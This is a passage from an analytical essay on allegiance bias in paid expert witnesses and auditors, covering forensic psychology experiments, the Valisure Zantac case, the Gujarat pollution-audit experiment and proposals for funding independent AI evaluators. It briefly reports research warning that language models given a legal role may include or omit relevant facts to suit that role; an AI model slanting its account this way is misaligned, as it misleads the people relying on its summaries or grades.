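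The weaker effect on the Static-99R fits the pattern in the Texas trials. The Static-99R is more mechanical, but it still left some room for judgment. On one file, participants' scores ran from 2 to 10 out of a possible 12, even though they had all read the same pages and taken the same course.

For the last column of the table, the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a trial with one expert on each side. Two standard errors on the checklist is 6 points. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should make the prosecution expert's score that much higher in fewer than 3% of pairs.

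The contrast between 3% and 29% overstates the effect of being hired. The 3% assumes that experts are as consistent as the checklist's published standard error implies, but these experts were less consistent. On one file, the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34. A 3-point gap between the sides with an effect size of 0.7, the middle of the reported range, implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points among experts on the same side. With that much spread, the prosecution expert would score more than 6 points higher in about 16% of pairs if being hired had no effect, and in about 31% if it produced an average gap of 3 points. Being hired therefore roughly doubled the number of large gaps.

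Three points is a little under 40% of the 7.8-point gap in the Texas trials. Points are a better basis for comparison here than effect sizes, which were at most 0.85 in the experiment and 1.03 in Texas and make the two results look closer than they are. The Texas standard deviation reflects real differences in psychopathy between offenders. The experiment's is smaller because it reflects only how much experts disagreed about a single man, and a smaller standard deviation makes the effect size larger.

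### What the experiment rules out

The experts were assigned to sides at random, so neither lawyers' choices nor experts' preferences can explain the difference in their scores. The two groups held similar attitudes to the laws on committing sex offenders, read the same files, met the same lawyer and earned the same fee. The difference must therefore have arisen after they learned which side they were on.

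The researchers also looked for traits that make some experts easier to sway, but experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict the effect. A few grossly biased participants did not account for it either. When participants guessed who was most easily swayed, they showed the same blind spot as the 95 evaluators in the survey. According to *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* (Childress, 2013), state employees suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones.

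Murrie and his colleagues say that only some of the experts were swayed. That is plausible, since the two sides' scores overlapped a great deal, but the study cannot show which experts were swayed, or how many, because each worked for only one side. A prosecution expert who gave a low score may have been unaffected, or may habitually score low and would have scored even lower for the defence. To identify the unaffected experts, researchers would need scores from the same people working for each side, or at least a record of how each expert scores when nobody has hired them.

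There was also no neutral group, so the 3-point gap may have come from prosecution experts scoring 1.5 points higher and defence experts 1.5 points lower, or from a shift on one side only. Which of these happened determines whether a court can treat the midpoint between two opposing experts as a fair estimate of what an independent expert would find.

The researchers argue that the real effect is probably larger. Their participants met the lawyer once, while experts in real cases may work with a legal team for months. Real experts also interview the offender themselves and decide which other sources to consult, so they have more chances to reach different conclusions. The argument is reasonable, but real cases also have restraints that the experiment lacked. An expert who expects cross-examination, and knows that the opposing expert will score the same offender, may avoid a score that is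 hard to defend. No experiment has compared the effect of these restraints with the effect of the added contact and discretion.

It is less certain how far the result extends beyond forensic psychology. In its final report to the National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces, the team says there is little reason to think other forensic work is immune, and that it is more concerned about procedures with looser scoring rules. The checklist has a manual, decades of research behind it and a standard training course. Rules for grading a chatbot's replies are often newer and looser, so by this reasoning AI harm evaluators could show more allegiance bias than these psychologists did, though nobody appears to have run the experiment on them.

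### When the evidence leaves room

Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) tested whether allegiance depends on the quality of the evidence. They recruited 100 experts on suggestibility, which is how easily questioning can distort what a witness remembers and reports. Each expert reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. The researchers randomly varied whether the prosecution or the defence had asked for the review and whether the officer's questioning was low or high in suggestiveness.

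When the questioning was highly suggestive, which side had hired the experts made no reliable difference to what they planned to say in court. When it was less suggestive, the experts concentrated more on points that helped the side that had hired them. Raters who judged the planned testimony blind saw the same pattern. Short gives an effect size of 0.84 for the difference in the share of statements favouring the prosecution, about as large as the biggest effect in the 2013 experiment.

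The retaining party, however, had no significant influence on how experts rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. Experts on both sides gave lower ratings when the questioning was suggestive, but they still planned to tell the court different things about the interview. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split among mock experts in Germany, whose selection of evidence favoured the retaining party while their credibility ratings did not. Comparing only the opposing experts' final ratings would have missed the bias in both studies.

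McAuliff and Arter suggest that allegiance is more likely when evidence is not blatantly flawed. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* (the title nearly reverses the finding) quotes them as adding that most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad, so the bias may be more common than people had thought. McAuliff and Arter tested only two versions of one interview, so the claim about middling evidence is an extrapolation. If it holds, which side hired an evaluator should matter little when a chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm, and more when it offers sympathy without suggesting that the child seek help.

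The study also found that experts dwelt more on the interview's faults than on its strengths, whichever side hired them. McAuliff and Arter explain that a good interview has to be nearly faultless throughout, and that one serious fault can discredit all of it. Reviewers of chat logs may have the same tendency, because one dangerous reply stands out among hundreds of ordinary ones. If so, comparing evaluators from the two sides would not reveal the tendency, because both would give more attention to harm than to safe behaviour.

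### Assigned sides outside psychology

Economists and legal scholars have run similar experiments with people who argue for a side instead of advising it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, randomly assigned 98 business students to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. The judge had awarded $30,560, and students whose guesses were close earned money or course credit.

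In the pairs that negotiated without further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by an average of $21,783, or about 70% of the award. The students had a reason to be accurate and nothing to gain from a biased guess, so the gap probably reflects what they believed. It also hindered settlement. Of these 26 pairs, 35% failed to settle within half an hour, even though every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

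The students' grades depended on how much they won or paid in the negotiation, whereas an expert witness is supposed to be indifferent to the outcome. The experiment shows that a role can distort an honest estimate, but it doesn't show that a neutral adviser's estimate would be distorted as much.

In a 1995 experiment by Lawrence Ponemon, accountants who work as litigation consultants made judgments in a simulated dispute that leaned towards the client. *More Than a Feelin'* describes a study in which Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students in a moot court competition to one side of an appeal, as an example of how a role can bias an advocate. The accountants are closer to expert witnesses than the students are, because the students' role is more like that of the lawyers who instruct experts. A lawyer who sincerely overrates the client's case will probably pass some of that confidence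 on to the expert.

In a 1954 study recounted by Babcock and colleagues, Hastorf and Cantril gave students a task much like counting harmful replies. Students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between the two universities and counted each team's infractions. Students from each university counted fewer infractions by their own team than students from the other university did. The students weren't randomly assigned to a university, so the result mixes selection with drift. But it is a reason not to assume that a count is objective because everyone watched the same event.

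Language models can show something similar. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines models that are given a legal role, such as defence attorney, and warns that they may include or omit legally relevant facts to suit that role. This is weaker evidence about experts, since a model told to act as an advocate may just be following its instructions. It is more relevant to evaluators who mention the client in the prompt when they use a model to summarise or grade chat logs.

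### Experts who choose their side

These experiments used random assignment, which removed selection, so they cannot show how much selection happens in practice. Part of it may come from experts choosing which side to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant in a death penalty case for the defence, the prosecution or the court. She also measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9. Of the 962 psychologists who received the survey, 351 completed it, and 206 of those worked where the death penalty applied and answered all the questions about whom they would work for.

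| Would accept death penalty cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, prosecution and court | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | None in this group |

Opponents of the death penalty were more likely to work only for the defence or to refuse capital cases. Each additional point of support more than tripled the odds that a psychologist would work for the prosecution, the defence and the court, rather than for the defence alone or only the defence and the court. Neal had expected strong supporters to work only for the prosecution, but none did. Forensic psychologists as a group had little enthusiasm for the death penalty, and 68% would work for any of the three.

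These answers suggest that self-selection alone creates only a small gap. A prosecutor could hire from the 140 psychologists who would work for all three, whose average support was 3.33. A defence lawyer could hire from those 140 and the 18 who avoid the prosecution, whose combined average was 3.18. If both lawyers picked at random, their experts' attitudes would differ by 0.15 points on average, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The gap would be large only if the defence lawyer looked for one of the 18.

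The survey measured psychologists' attitudes and stated willingness. Neal did not test whether those who oppose the death penalty also reach different conclusions about defendants, and the answers date from 2010. Self-selection may be stronger among people who test chatbots, since some come from advocacy groups and others from AI companies, but no comparable survey of them appears to exist.

Experts can also drop out after seeing the evidence. In McAuliff and Arter's experiment, experts the prosecution approached were more willing to testify when the interview was sound, and those the defence approached were more willing when it was flawed. Declining is sensible when an expert has nothing useful to tell the client, but it also selects for experts who agree with the client.

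### A model of selection and drift

The size of the lawyer's contribution depends on how many experts the lawyer can consult and how much they differ. Let an expert's *lean* be the distance between that expert's finding and the average expert's finding on the same material when nobody has hired either of them. Count each expert's drift as positive when it raises the score. For a plaintiff's expert P and a defence expert D:

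gap = selection + drift

selection = lean of P − lean of D

drift = drift of P − drift of D

Now suppose that leans follow a bell curve with an average of zero. A plaintiff's lawyer asks five experts for a preliminary opinion and hires the one who finds the most harm. Some of the five will lean towards the defence and some towards the plaintiff, but the lawyer always takes the highest. The expected lean of the highest of *n* experts, in standard deviations, is

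E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of experts who lean less than *x*. The formula adds up every possible lean, weighted by the chance that one expert has it and the other *n* − 1 all fall below it. For five experts the answer is about 1.16. An expert with that lean finds more harm than about 88% of colleagues would, and has not drifted at all.

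| Experts consulted by each side | Expected lean of the one hired | Expected gap if both sides do this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

All figures are in standard deviations of experts' findings on the same material. The effect sizes from the 2013 experiment are in nearly the same unit, so they are roughly comparable. Drift on the checklist was between 0.55 and 0.85 for both sides together. If one side consults five experts and the other hires the first it finds, selection produces a larger gap, 1.16. If both sides consult five, the gap from selection is almost three times the largest measured drift. Consulting another five experts adds less than the first five did, so a lawyer can get most of the benefit without a large budget.

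The example assumes that the lawyer learns exactly what each expert would find. Lawyers come close to that when they collect preliminary opinions, as Texas defence lawyers did. A lawyer who goes by reputation knows less, so the expected lean is multiplied by the correlation between reputation and the actual finding, where 1 would be perfect foresight. With five candidates on each side, a correlation of only 0.37 is enough to create a gap of 0.85, as large as the strongest drift in the experiment. Reputations do carry some information, since Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that evaluators differ habitually in their judgments of sanity and fitness for trial as well as in their checklist scores.

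Lawyers also care about an expert's qualifications, fee and manner in front of a jury, and an extreme opinion may be easy to attack. Selection by opinion would therefore be weaker than the table suggests.

The model also shows that several explanations could fit the 7.8-point gap in the Texas records. Two of them assume a standard deviation of 4.3 points, as estimated from the experiment, and a drift of 3 points. If each side had consulted two experts, selection would add about 4.9 points, for a total of 7.9. If the defence had consulted five and the other side only one, selection would add 5.0, for a total of 8.0. The gap would also fit if lawyers chose experts at random and months of contact produced a drift of 7.8 points. These explanations call for different remedies, but they predict almost the same scores in court.

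Adding the two components is also a simplification. An expert who already scores near the top of a scale has little room to drift upwards, so the total would be smaller than the sum. Neal suspects the opposite, because an expert whose attitudes already suit the client may be especially receptive to the lawyer's view of the case. An experiment could test this by measuring each expert's usual scoring before assigning them to a side.

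No one has published an estimate of how much AI harm evaluators differ in their leanings before they are hired, or of how much being hired shifts their judgment. The differences in leanings would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could give the same chat logs to several dozen evaluators whom no lawyer had hired and record how much their findings differed. That would show how much a lawyer could gain by choosing among them.

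### Why being hired might change a judgment

Psychologists disagree about why experts drift toward the side that hires them. According to *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), Stanley Brodsky attributes it to group loyalty, while Tess Neal and Thomas Grisso point to ordinary habits of thought, such as favouring evidence that confirms what one already suspects. Others blame a conscious wish to earn more money. Murrie and Boccaccini think any of these could play a part, depending on the expert and the case.

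Selective attention has the best experimental support. In the damages experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked some of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and 96% of these pairs settled. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. These results suggest that the students had read the unfavourable evidence but gave it too little weight until they had to write it down. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reached the same conclusion from a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*.

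One-sided information is a related but separate explanation. A lawyer can send an expert only the helpful documents, or send everything with a letter explaining what it proves. Short had 82 people judge how coercive a police interrogation was after reading it alone, with material from the prosecution, or with material from the defence. The readers sided with whichever team they had been assigned to. But their packets included emails between the lawyer and the expert, so being on a team may have influenced them as well as the arguments they read. Experiments that used only partisan letters from the retaining party have had mixed results. One-sided documents cannot explain the 2013 findings because everyone had the same file, though the lawyer's remarks were one-sided.

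The effect of team loyalty is harder to isolate. McAuliff and Arter did not tell their experts what to look for, but the experts still searched for points that would help whoever had asked them. They may have felt that they belonged to the team, or they may only have worked out what the client needed and kept that in mind. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to tell some experts the client's position without placing them on the client's side.

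Researchers have hardly tested the hope of repeat work separately. In the 2013 experiment, the lawyer hinted at future jobs to everyone, so there is no group without the hint to compare. The business students showed a strong bias with no future employer to please, so drift can occur without this motive, though the motive may still add to it. Murrie believes that the bias is unconscious, and he told Childress that the forensic psychologists he has worked with want to make the right call. He may well be right about most of them. But the experiment recorded scores, not reasons, so it cannot distinguish an expert who deliberately added 3 points to win another contract from one who added them unconsciously. Everyone also earned the same $400, so the results cannot show whether a larger fee, or one that depended on the finding, would have moved the scores further.

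## Does it matter who pays and how?

Researchers have changed evaluators' pay by experiment in only one setting. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Researchers began choosing and paying the auditors for some of the plants and re-checking the readings. Auditors of those plants became about 80% less likely to report a dirty reading as a clean one. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on expert witnesses or AI harm evaluators. The evidence about them consists of the incentives that each form of payment creates and a few disputes in which outsiders could compare the payments with the findings.

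### What each form of payment rewards

An evaluator's financial incentive is the extra income that comes from a finding that helps the payer. Some of it may arrive at once and the rest through later work:

incentive = (fee for a helpful finding − fee for an unhelpful one) + (chance of more work after a helpful finding − chance after an unhelpful one) × value of that work

An evaluator who charges $400 an hour for 50 hours earns $20,000 whatever the result, so the fee itself creates no incentive to favour either finding. Suppose, though, that the law firm has another $200,000 of work to hand out, and the evaluator's chance of getting it is 60% after a helpful finding and 20% after an unhelpful one. The helpful finding is then worth an extra $80,000 on average. A $20,000 bonus for a favourable result would look far worse to a jury, but it would create only a quarter of the incentive.

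| Form of payment | What a helpful finding adds to the evaluator's income | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly or fixed fee for a single job | Nothing | A professor who testifies once |
| Hourly or fixed fee with repeat business | A better chance of later work | George Martindale's $35 for each X-ray report |
| Fee that depends on the result | The fee itself | The screening company N&M's $750 for each diagnosed client |
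| Share of a recovery | A percentage of the settlement or award | Valisure's whistleblower suit over Zantac |
| Grant | Nothing at once, but perhaps a better chance of renewal | A university test that a foundation funds |
| Salary | Nothing at once, but perhaps promotion or standing | Pennsylvania's test of Character.AI |

An evaluator can be paid a flat fee by someone whose own pay depends on the result. Martindale's $35 came from N&M, whose main client paid only for positive diagnoses. An AI harm evaluator on an hourly rate may be in a similar position, because plaintiffs' lawyers in injury cases usually work for a share of the recovery and earn nothing if the suit fails. So it is worth asking how both the evaluator and the payer are paid.

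While a grant lasts, the evaluator's funding does not depend on the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. It treated philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period. It gave only partial marks to free computing credits from a provider. A researcher who tests a chatbot on credits from its developer receives no fee, but the developer might withhold the next batch after a harsh finding. The paper classified these arrangements and did not test whether findings differ between them. Grants can also encourage bias, because a group whose donors give money to fight a particular harm has a reason to keep finding it.

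None of this covers motives other than money, so even a perfectly neutral fee would probably leave some drift.

### Valisure and Zantac

A share of the money recovered in a lawsuit can be worth far more than any fee. In September 2019 Valisure, a private laboratory in New Haven, Connecticut, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over ranitidine, the heartburn drug sold as Zantac. According to BioPharma Dive, Valisure said it had found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in every lot it tested, and it wanted all ranitidine products recalled.

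On 2 October the FDA criticised the method of an unnamed "third-party laboratory". The laboratory had heated its samples, and heating ranitidine creates NDMA. The FDA had published the method, but for testing certain blood pressure drugs. The agency found much lower NDMA levels with a method that does not use high temperatures. Valisure replied that it had also developed a body-temperature test that did not itself create NDMA.

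The simulated stomach tests had a different weakness, the amount of sodium nitrite, a salt, that Valisure added. Robin Rosenberg, the federal judge who dismissed thousands of Zantac injury suits in 2022, wrote that Valisure detected no NDMA at nitrite concentrations closer to what a person could safely swallow. Legal Newsline's *Huge payday for lab behind Zantac cancer lawsuits* (2024) quotes her ruling. Legal Newsline belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns against such suits, and its articles are openly hostile to Valisure.

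But Valisure had found a real problem. The FDA's early tests also found NDMA above the acceptable limit of 96 nanograms a day in some samples. In April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw every ranitidine product, after new tests prompted by information from outside laboratories confirmed that NDMA builds up in the drug during normal storage, and faster in heat. Many samples were still acceptable, but the agency could not know how long or how warm a given packet had been kept. Valisure was therefore right that the drug was unstable, but by the FDA's account its heated test greatly exaggerated the amount of NDMA. That combination could result from allegiance bias, or from an honest laboratory applying a published method to the wrong drug.

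Valisure also sued GSK, the drug's original maker, under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party sue a company on the government's behalf for cheating public programmes and keep part of what the government recovers. Valisure's *First Amended Complaint* names the United States, 27 states and the District of Columbia as plaintiffs. *GSK whistleblower claims drugmaker cheated US government over Zantac cancer risk* (Stempel, 2024) reports that Valisure accused GSK of hiding the risks for nearly four decades while public health programmes paid for prescriptions. Fierce Pharma's *Lab at center of Zantac saga claims GSK hid drug's risks* reports that Valisure also alleged GSK had destroyed pills and batches of the active ingredient despite a court order to preserve potential evidence.

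The case began in 2019, the year of the petition, and stayed under seal until 2024 (Harroff, 2025, *GSK Inks $67M Deal To Resolve Zantac Cancer Risk FCA Suit*). Such suits start in secret so that the government can investigate. So for more than four years, people who read Valisure's findings could not have known that the laboratory might earn millions from them.

GSK's *Annual Report 2025* puts the settlement at $70 million, under an agreement signed on 3 April 2025, and records that the suit has been dismissed. Court papers give $67.5 million, of which $61.9 million went to the federal government and $5.6 million to states, according to Legal Newsline's *Millions on the way to lab that created controversial Zantac scare* (2025). Neither source explains the $2.5 million difference. One guess is that it covers Valisure's legal costs, which a defendant in these suits usually pays separately.

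The amount Valisure received does not appear to be public. A whistleblower gets 25% to 30% of the recovery when the government declines to join the suit, as it did here. Valisure's share of the $67.5 million settlement would therefore be between $16.9 million and $20.3 million, before it paid any portion owed to its lawyers. At those rates, each extra 10 percentage points on the chance of winning such a settlement was worth $1.7 million to $2 million to the laboratory. The Justice Department declines most whistleblower suits, although Legal Newsline treats its refusal to join this one as a sign of a weak case.

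Lawyers may not pay an expert witness a fee that depends on the result. Valisure's reward was legal because it came from its own suit. But the law firm Wisner Baum both represented Valisure and helped lead the injury litigation, where plaintiffs' lawyers cited Valisure's work as independent. In 2024 GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 injury claims, while denying all the allegations. An AI harm evaluator could try the same route, because government agencies buy chatbots. If it concluded that a developer had misled an agency about safety, it could sue on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered.

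Valisure later heated acne products to 170 degrees Fahrenheit, which it called a reasonable estimate of the temperature in a hot car or shipping container, and reported high levels of benzene, another carcinogen. More than a dozen class actions followed. The FDA tested 95 products and found raised levels in six. In both episodes, the FDA found less than Valisure did, which suggests that Valisure's stake may have affected its results. Showing that it did would require comparing Valisure's record with those of laboratories that had nothing to gain.

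### Evaluators paid with public money

Pennsylvania's investigator earned the same salary whatever Character.AI's chatbots said and had no client to lose, which removes the most obvious financial incentive for bias. But a state that sues is still a party, and the people who work on its case know which result it wants. In both the Texas commitment trials and the 2013 experiment, experts gave higher scores when they worked for the state, or believed they did, than when they were on the defence side. Defence experts scoring too low may explain some or all of either gap.

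Public funding can even depend on the result. The economist Roger Koppl and the criminologist Meghan Sacks pointed out in 2013 that some American crime laboratories receive money for each conviction. In North Carolina, for example, courts charge a convicted defendant $600 if the state laboratory's tests were part of the investigation. The analysts draw ordinary salaries and may never think about the fee, but their employer receives it only if the defendant is convicted. Koppl and Sacks based their argument on incentives and did not show that laboratories with conviction fees make more errors than those without.

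Attorneys general sometimes hire private law firms, and the firm can end up paying the experts instead of the state. Under a contingency contract, the firm pays the costs of the case, including the evaluators, and takes a percentage if the state wins. States used such contracts against tobacco companies in the 1990s. The California Supreme Court allowed them in 2010, in a case about lead paint, as long as government lawyers keep control of the suit. An evaluator in such a case formally works for the state, but the firm that hired the evaluator loses the money it spent if the tests find nothing. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 share outside counsel. The fee terms don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether those lawyers have a stake in the outcome.

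A regulator that runs tests without suing has a weaker incentive to find fault. The FDA stood to gain no money from the Zantac dispute, and its findings hurt both sides. It rejected the laboratory's highest readings in 2019 and removed the manufacturers' product from the market in 2020. It had a reputation to protect, since it had approved the drug and left it on sale for decades, but that would have been a reason to play down the problem.

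### When the developer chooses the auditor

Developers have the opposite interest from plaintiffs and more control over the test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluation mostly happens because a developer has volunteered for it or commissioned it. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. A developer can therefore keep an unfavorable result private, much as a law firm can with a consulting expert's report. The contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result was softened or left out.

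In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide these evaluations. Embedding should give evaluators better evidence, but it also makes them more dependent on the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. They also cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that found many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. If so, an auditor could be sympathetic to a developer even if the developer didn't seek a sympathetic one.

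Credit ratings are the usual cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling securities paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could take the same securities to another. Both parts of allegiance bias were therefore possible, since banks could select the most lenient agency and agencies could drift towards leniency to keep their clients. Securities built on risky mortgages received top grades, investors relied on the grades, and the securities collapsed with the housing market. Payment was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

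An audit before a product's release also lacks scrutiny from an opposing expert. If a family's evaluator exaggerates in a lawsuit, the company can hire its own expert to challenge the report. Nobody has the same opportunity when a developer's auditor is too lenient, because the audit may be confidential and no one has yet been hurt.

A company can pay for a test without choosing the tester. Since 1992, American drug makers have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of their products. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its drug to a rival regulator or get its fee back. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that insurers pay instead. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would risk their own money on each assessment and would want it to be accurate. That incentive seems to hold only until somebody is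 injured. Liability insurers commonly pay for the defence once a suit begins, so the same insurer might then hire experts to deny the harm.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution auditing in Gujarat had the same flaw as the credit-rating market because each audited plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee. A scheme dating from 1996 required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and tested an alternative over two years.

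In one group, plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The researchers took their own measurements at plants in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, a suspicious number of reports fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters reduced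 theirs. Gujarat adopted random assignment in its rules in 2015.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were more truthful under the new one. The new system therefore changed how individual auditors reported, and the improvement did not come only from selecting better auditors. The same distinction between selection and changes in reporting is used for expert witnesses.

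A simple model shows why re-checks and random assignment might work better together. Let *g* be what an auditor gains from a false report, *q* the chance of a re-check and *L* the loss if the re-check exposes the report. Lying pays if

*g* > *q* × *L*

If one report in five is re-checked, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 to remove the temptation for the evaluator who stood to gain $80,000 in later work. If random assignment prevents the client from offering more work, the gain might shrink to, say, the $5,000 saved by not doing the job properly. A penalty just over $25,000 would then be enough.

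The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them together. The misreporting it studied was also closer to fraud than to allegiance bias, since a reading placed just under the limit is unlikely to be an unconscious error. Money may have less effect on evaluators who sincerely believe their findings. The engineers could also measure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument can measure whether a chatbot's reply "encourages self-harm". A second evaluator could, however, reread the same saved conversation, while a second engineer can't re-measure past emissions.

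### Funds, laws and standards for AI evaluators

Of the proposals for AI, the one by Kalkar and colleagues is closest to the Gujarat system. It would use independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set safety criteria. The law would make AI companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the IVO for each test. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

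IVOs would be paid as they completed each stage of work, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment. They could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which guards against bias in both directions. The same rule in litigation would ban N&M's fee for each positive diagnosis. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

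Compulsory payment is important to the plan. Kalkar and colleagues compare the plan with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta placed an initial $130 million in an irrevocable trust for the board, and the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts. But the board still relies on Meta for more money, so the company could let its funding run out.

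The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors by lottery, but under the proposal IVOs would bid for work and a committee would choose among them by competition or rotation. An evaluator who needs to win the next bid still has a reason to please the committee. If the committee came to prefer evaluators who find many faults, or few, evaluators would again have an incentive to skew their findings. A lottery among the qualified bidders would be safer. The people who wrote the proposal also have an interest in it, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, and such organisations could receive money from the fund.

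Legislators have so far paid more attention to who may evaluate AI than to who pays.

| Measure | What it does | Does it limit how plaintiffs pay evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets organisations apply to the state for IVO status; no developer has to use one | No |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No, though some evaluators may have to register |
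| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a trial with up to five IVOs | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed in Congress) | Would require the largest developers to have an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months | No |

Published accounts of SB 813 conflict. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026, with a state agency deciding who qualifies. AI Frontiers reports that it failed. In its description of the bill, the attorney general would accredit verifiers, and developers who met the verifiers' standards would be protected from injury suits. The two accounts may describe different versions of the bill.

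Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the developers they audit. That phrase could rule out shareholders and consultants with other contracts. It can hardly rule out every payment from the developer unless someone else pays for the audit, as the proposed fund would.

Connecticut's verification pilot could affect lawsuits most directly, because a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. A jury could then see a state-approved assessment that the developer paid for, while the evaluator for the family suing would have no equivalent status.

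Voluntary standards also concentrate on ties to developers. AEF-1, written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including access to the model, adequate resources and freedom to analyse the results. Under its conflict rule, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, evaluators must step aside if they or an immediate relative own shares in the company under test. Someone who owned no shares but made a living from law firms that sue the company would meet this rule. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They wrote these proposals for audits of developers, and several of them work for organisations that test developers'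 models. The duty to disclose could easily be applied to evaluators hired for a lawsuit, but nobody has yet extended it that far.

### Would anyone else pay for the tests?

Strict limits on plaintiffs' money could leave some harms untested. Developers have little reason to fund a search for injuries they would have to pay for, and most of the new audit laws and bills concern catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues note that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot is far below that threshold. The Zantac case supports the same point, because the FDA learned of the NDMA from an outside laboratory after the drug had been on sale for more than 30 years. Defendants' interests can also be useful. A lawyer for asbestos companies helped start the study that exposed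 the plaintiffs' X-ray readings.

The person who pays for the search need not control the measurement. Valisure's petition led the FDA to run its own tests, and the agency confirmed the instability but discarded the inflated readings. Litigation money is also a poor guide to where harm is greatest. It goes to injuries that are expensive, easy to attribute and caused by a company that can pay, so small losses spread over many users attract little testing from either side.

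The reply works only if somebody will pay for the second measurement. In the Zantac case, a well-funded regulator already had the laboratories. There is no equivalent for chatbots, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions their plan needs do not exist. Until they do, a ban on plaintiff-funded tests would remove evidence of harm without replacing it. Scarce money would be better spent on independently re-testing the findings that plaintiffs and developers have already bought. The reserve in the proposed fund could pay for this, but developers would supply the money and would be reluctant to finance a test that might confirm a plaintiff's case.

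## Where could the payer's interest enter a test of an AI system?

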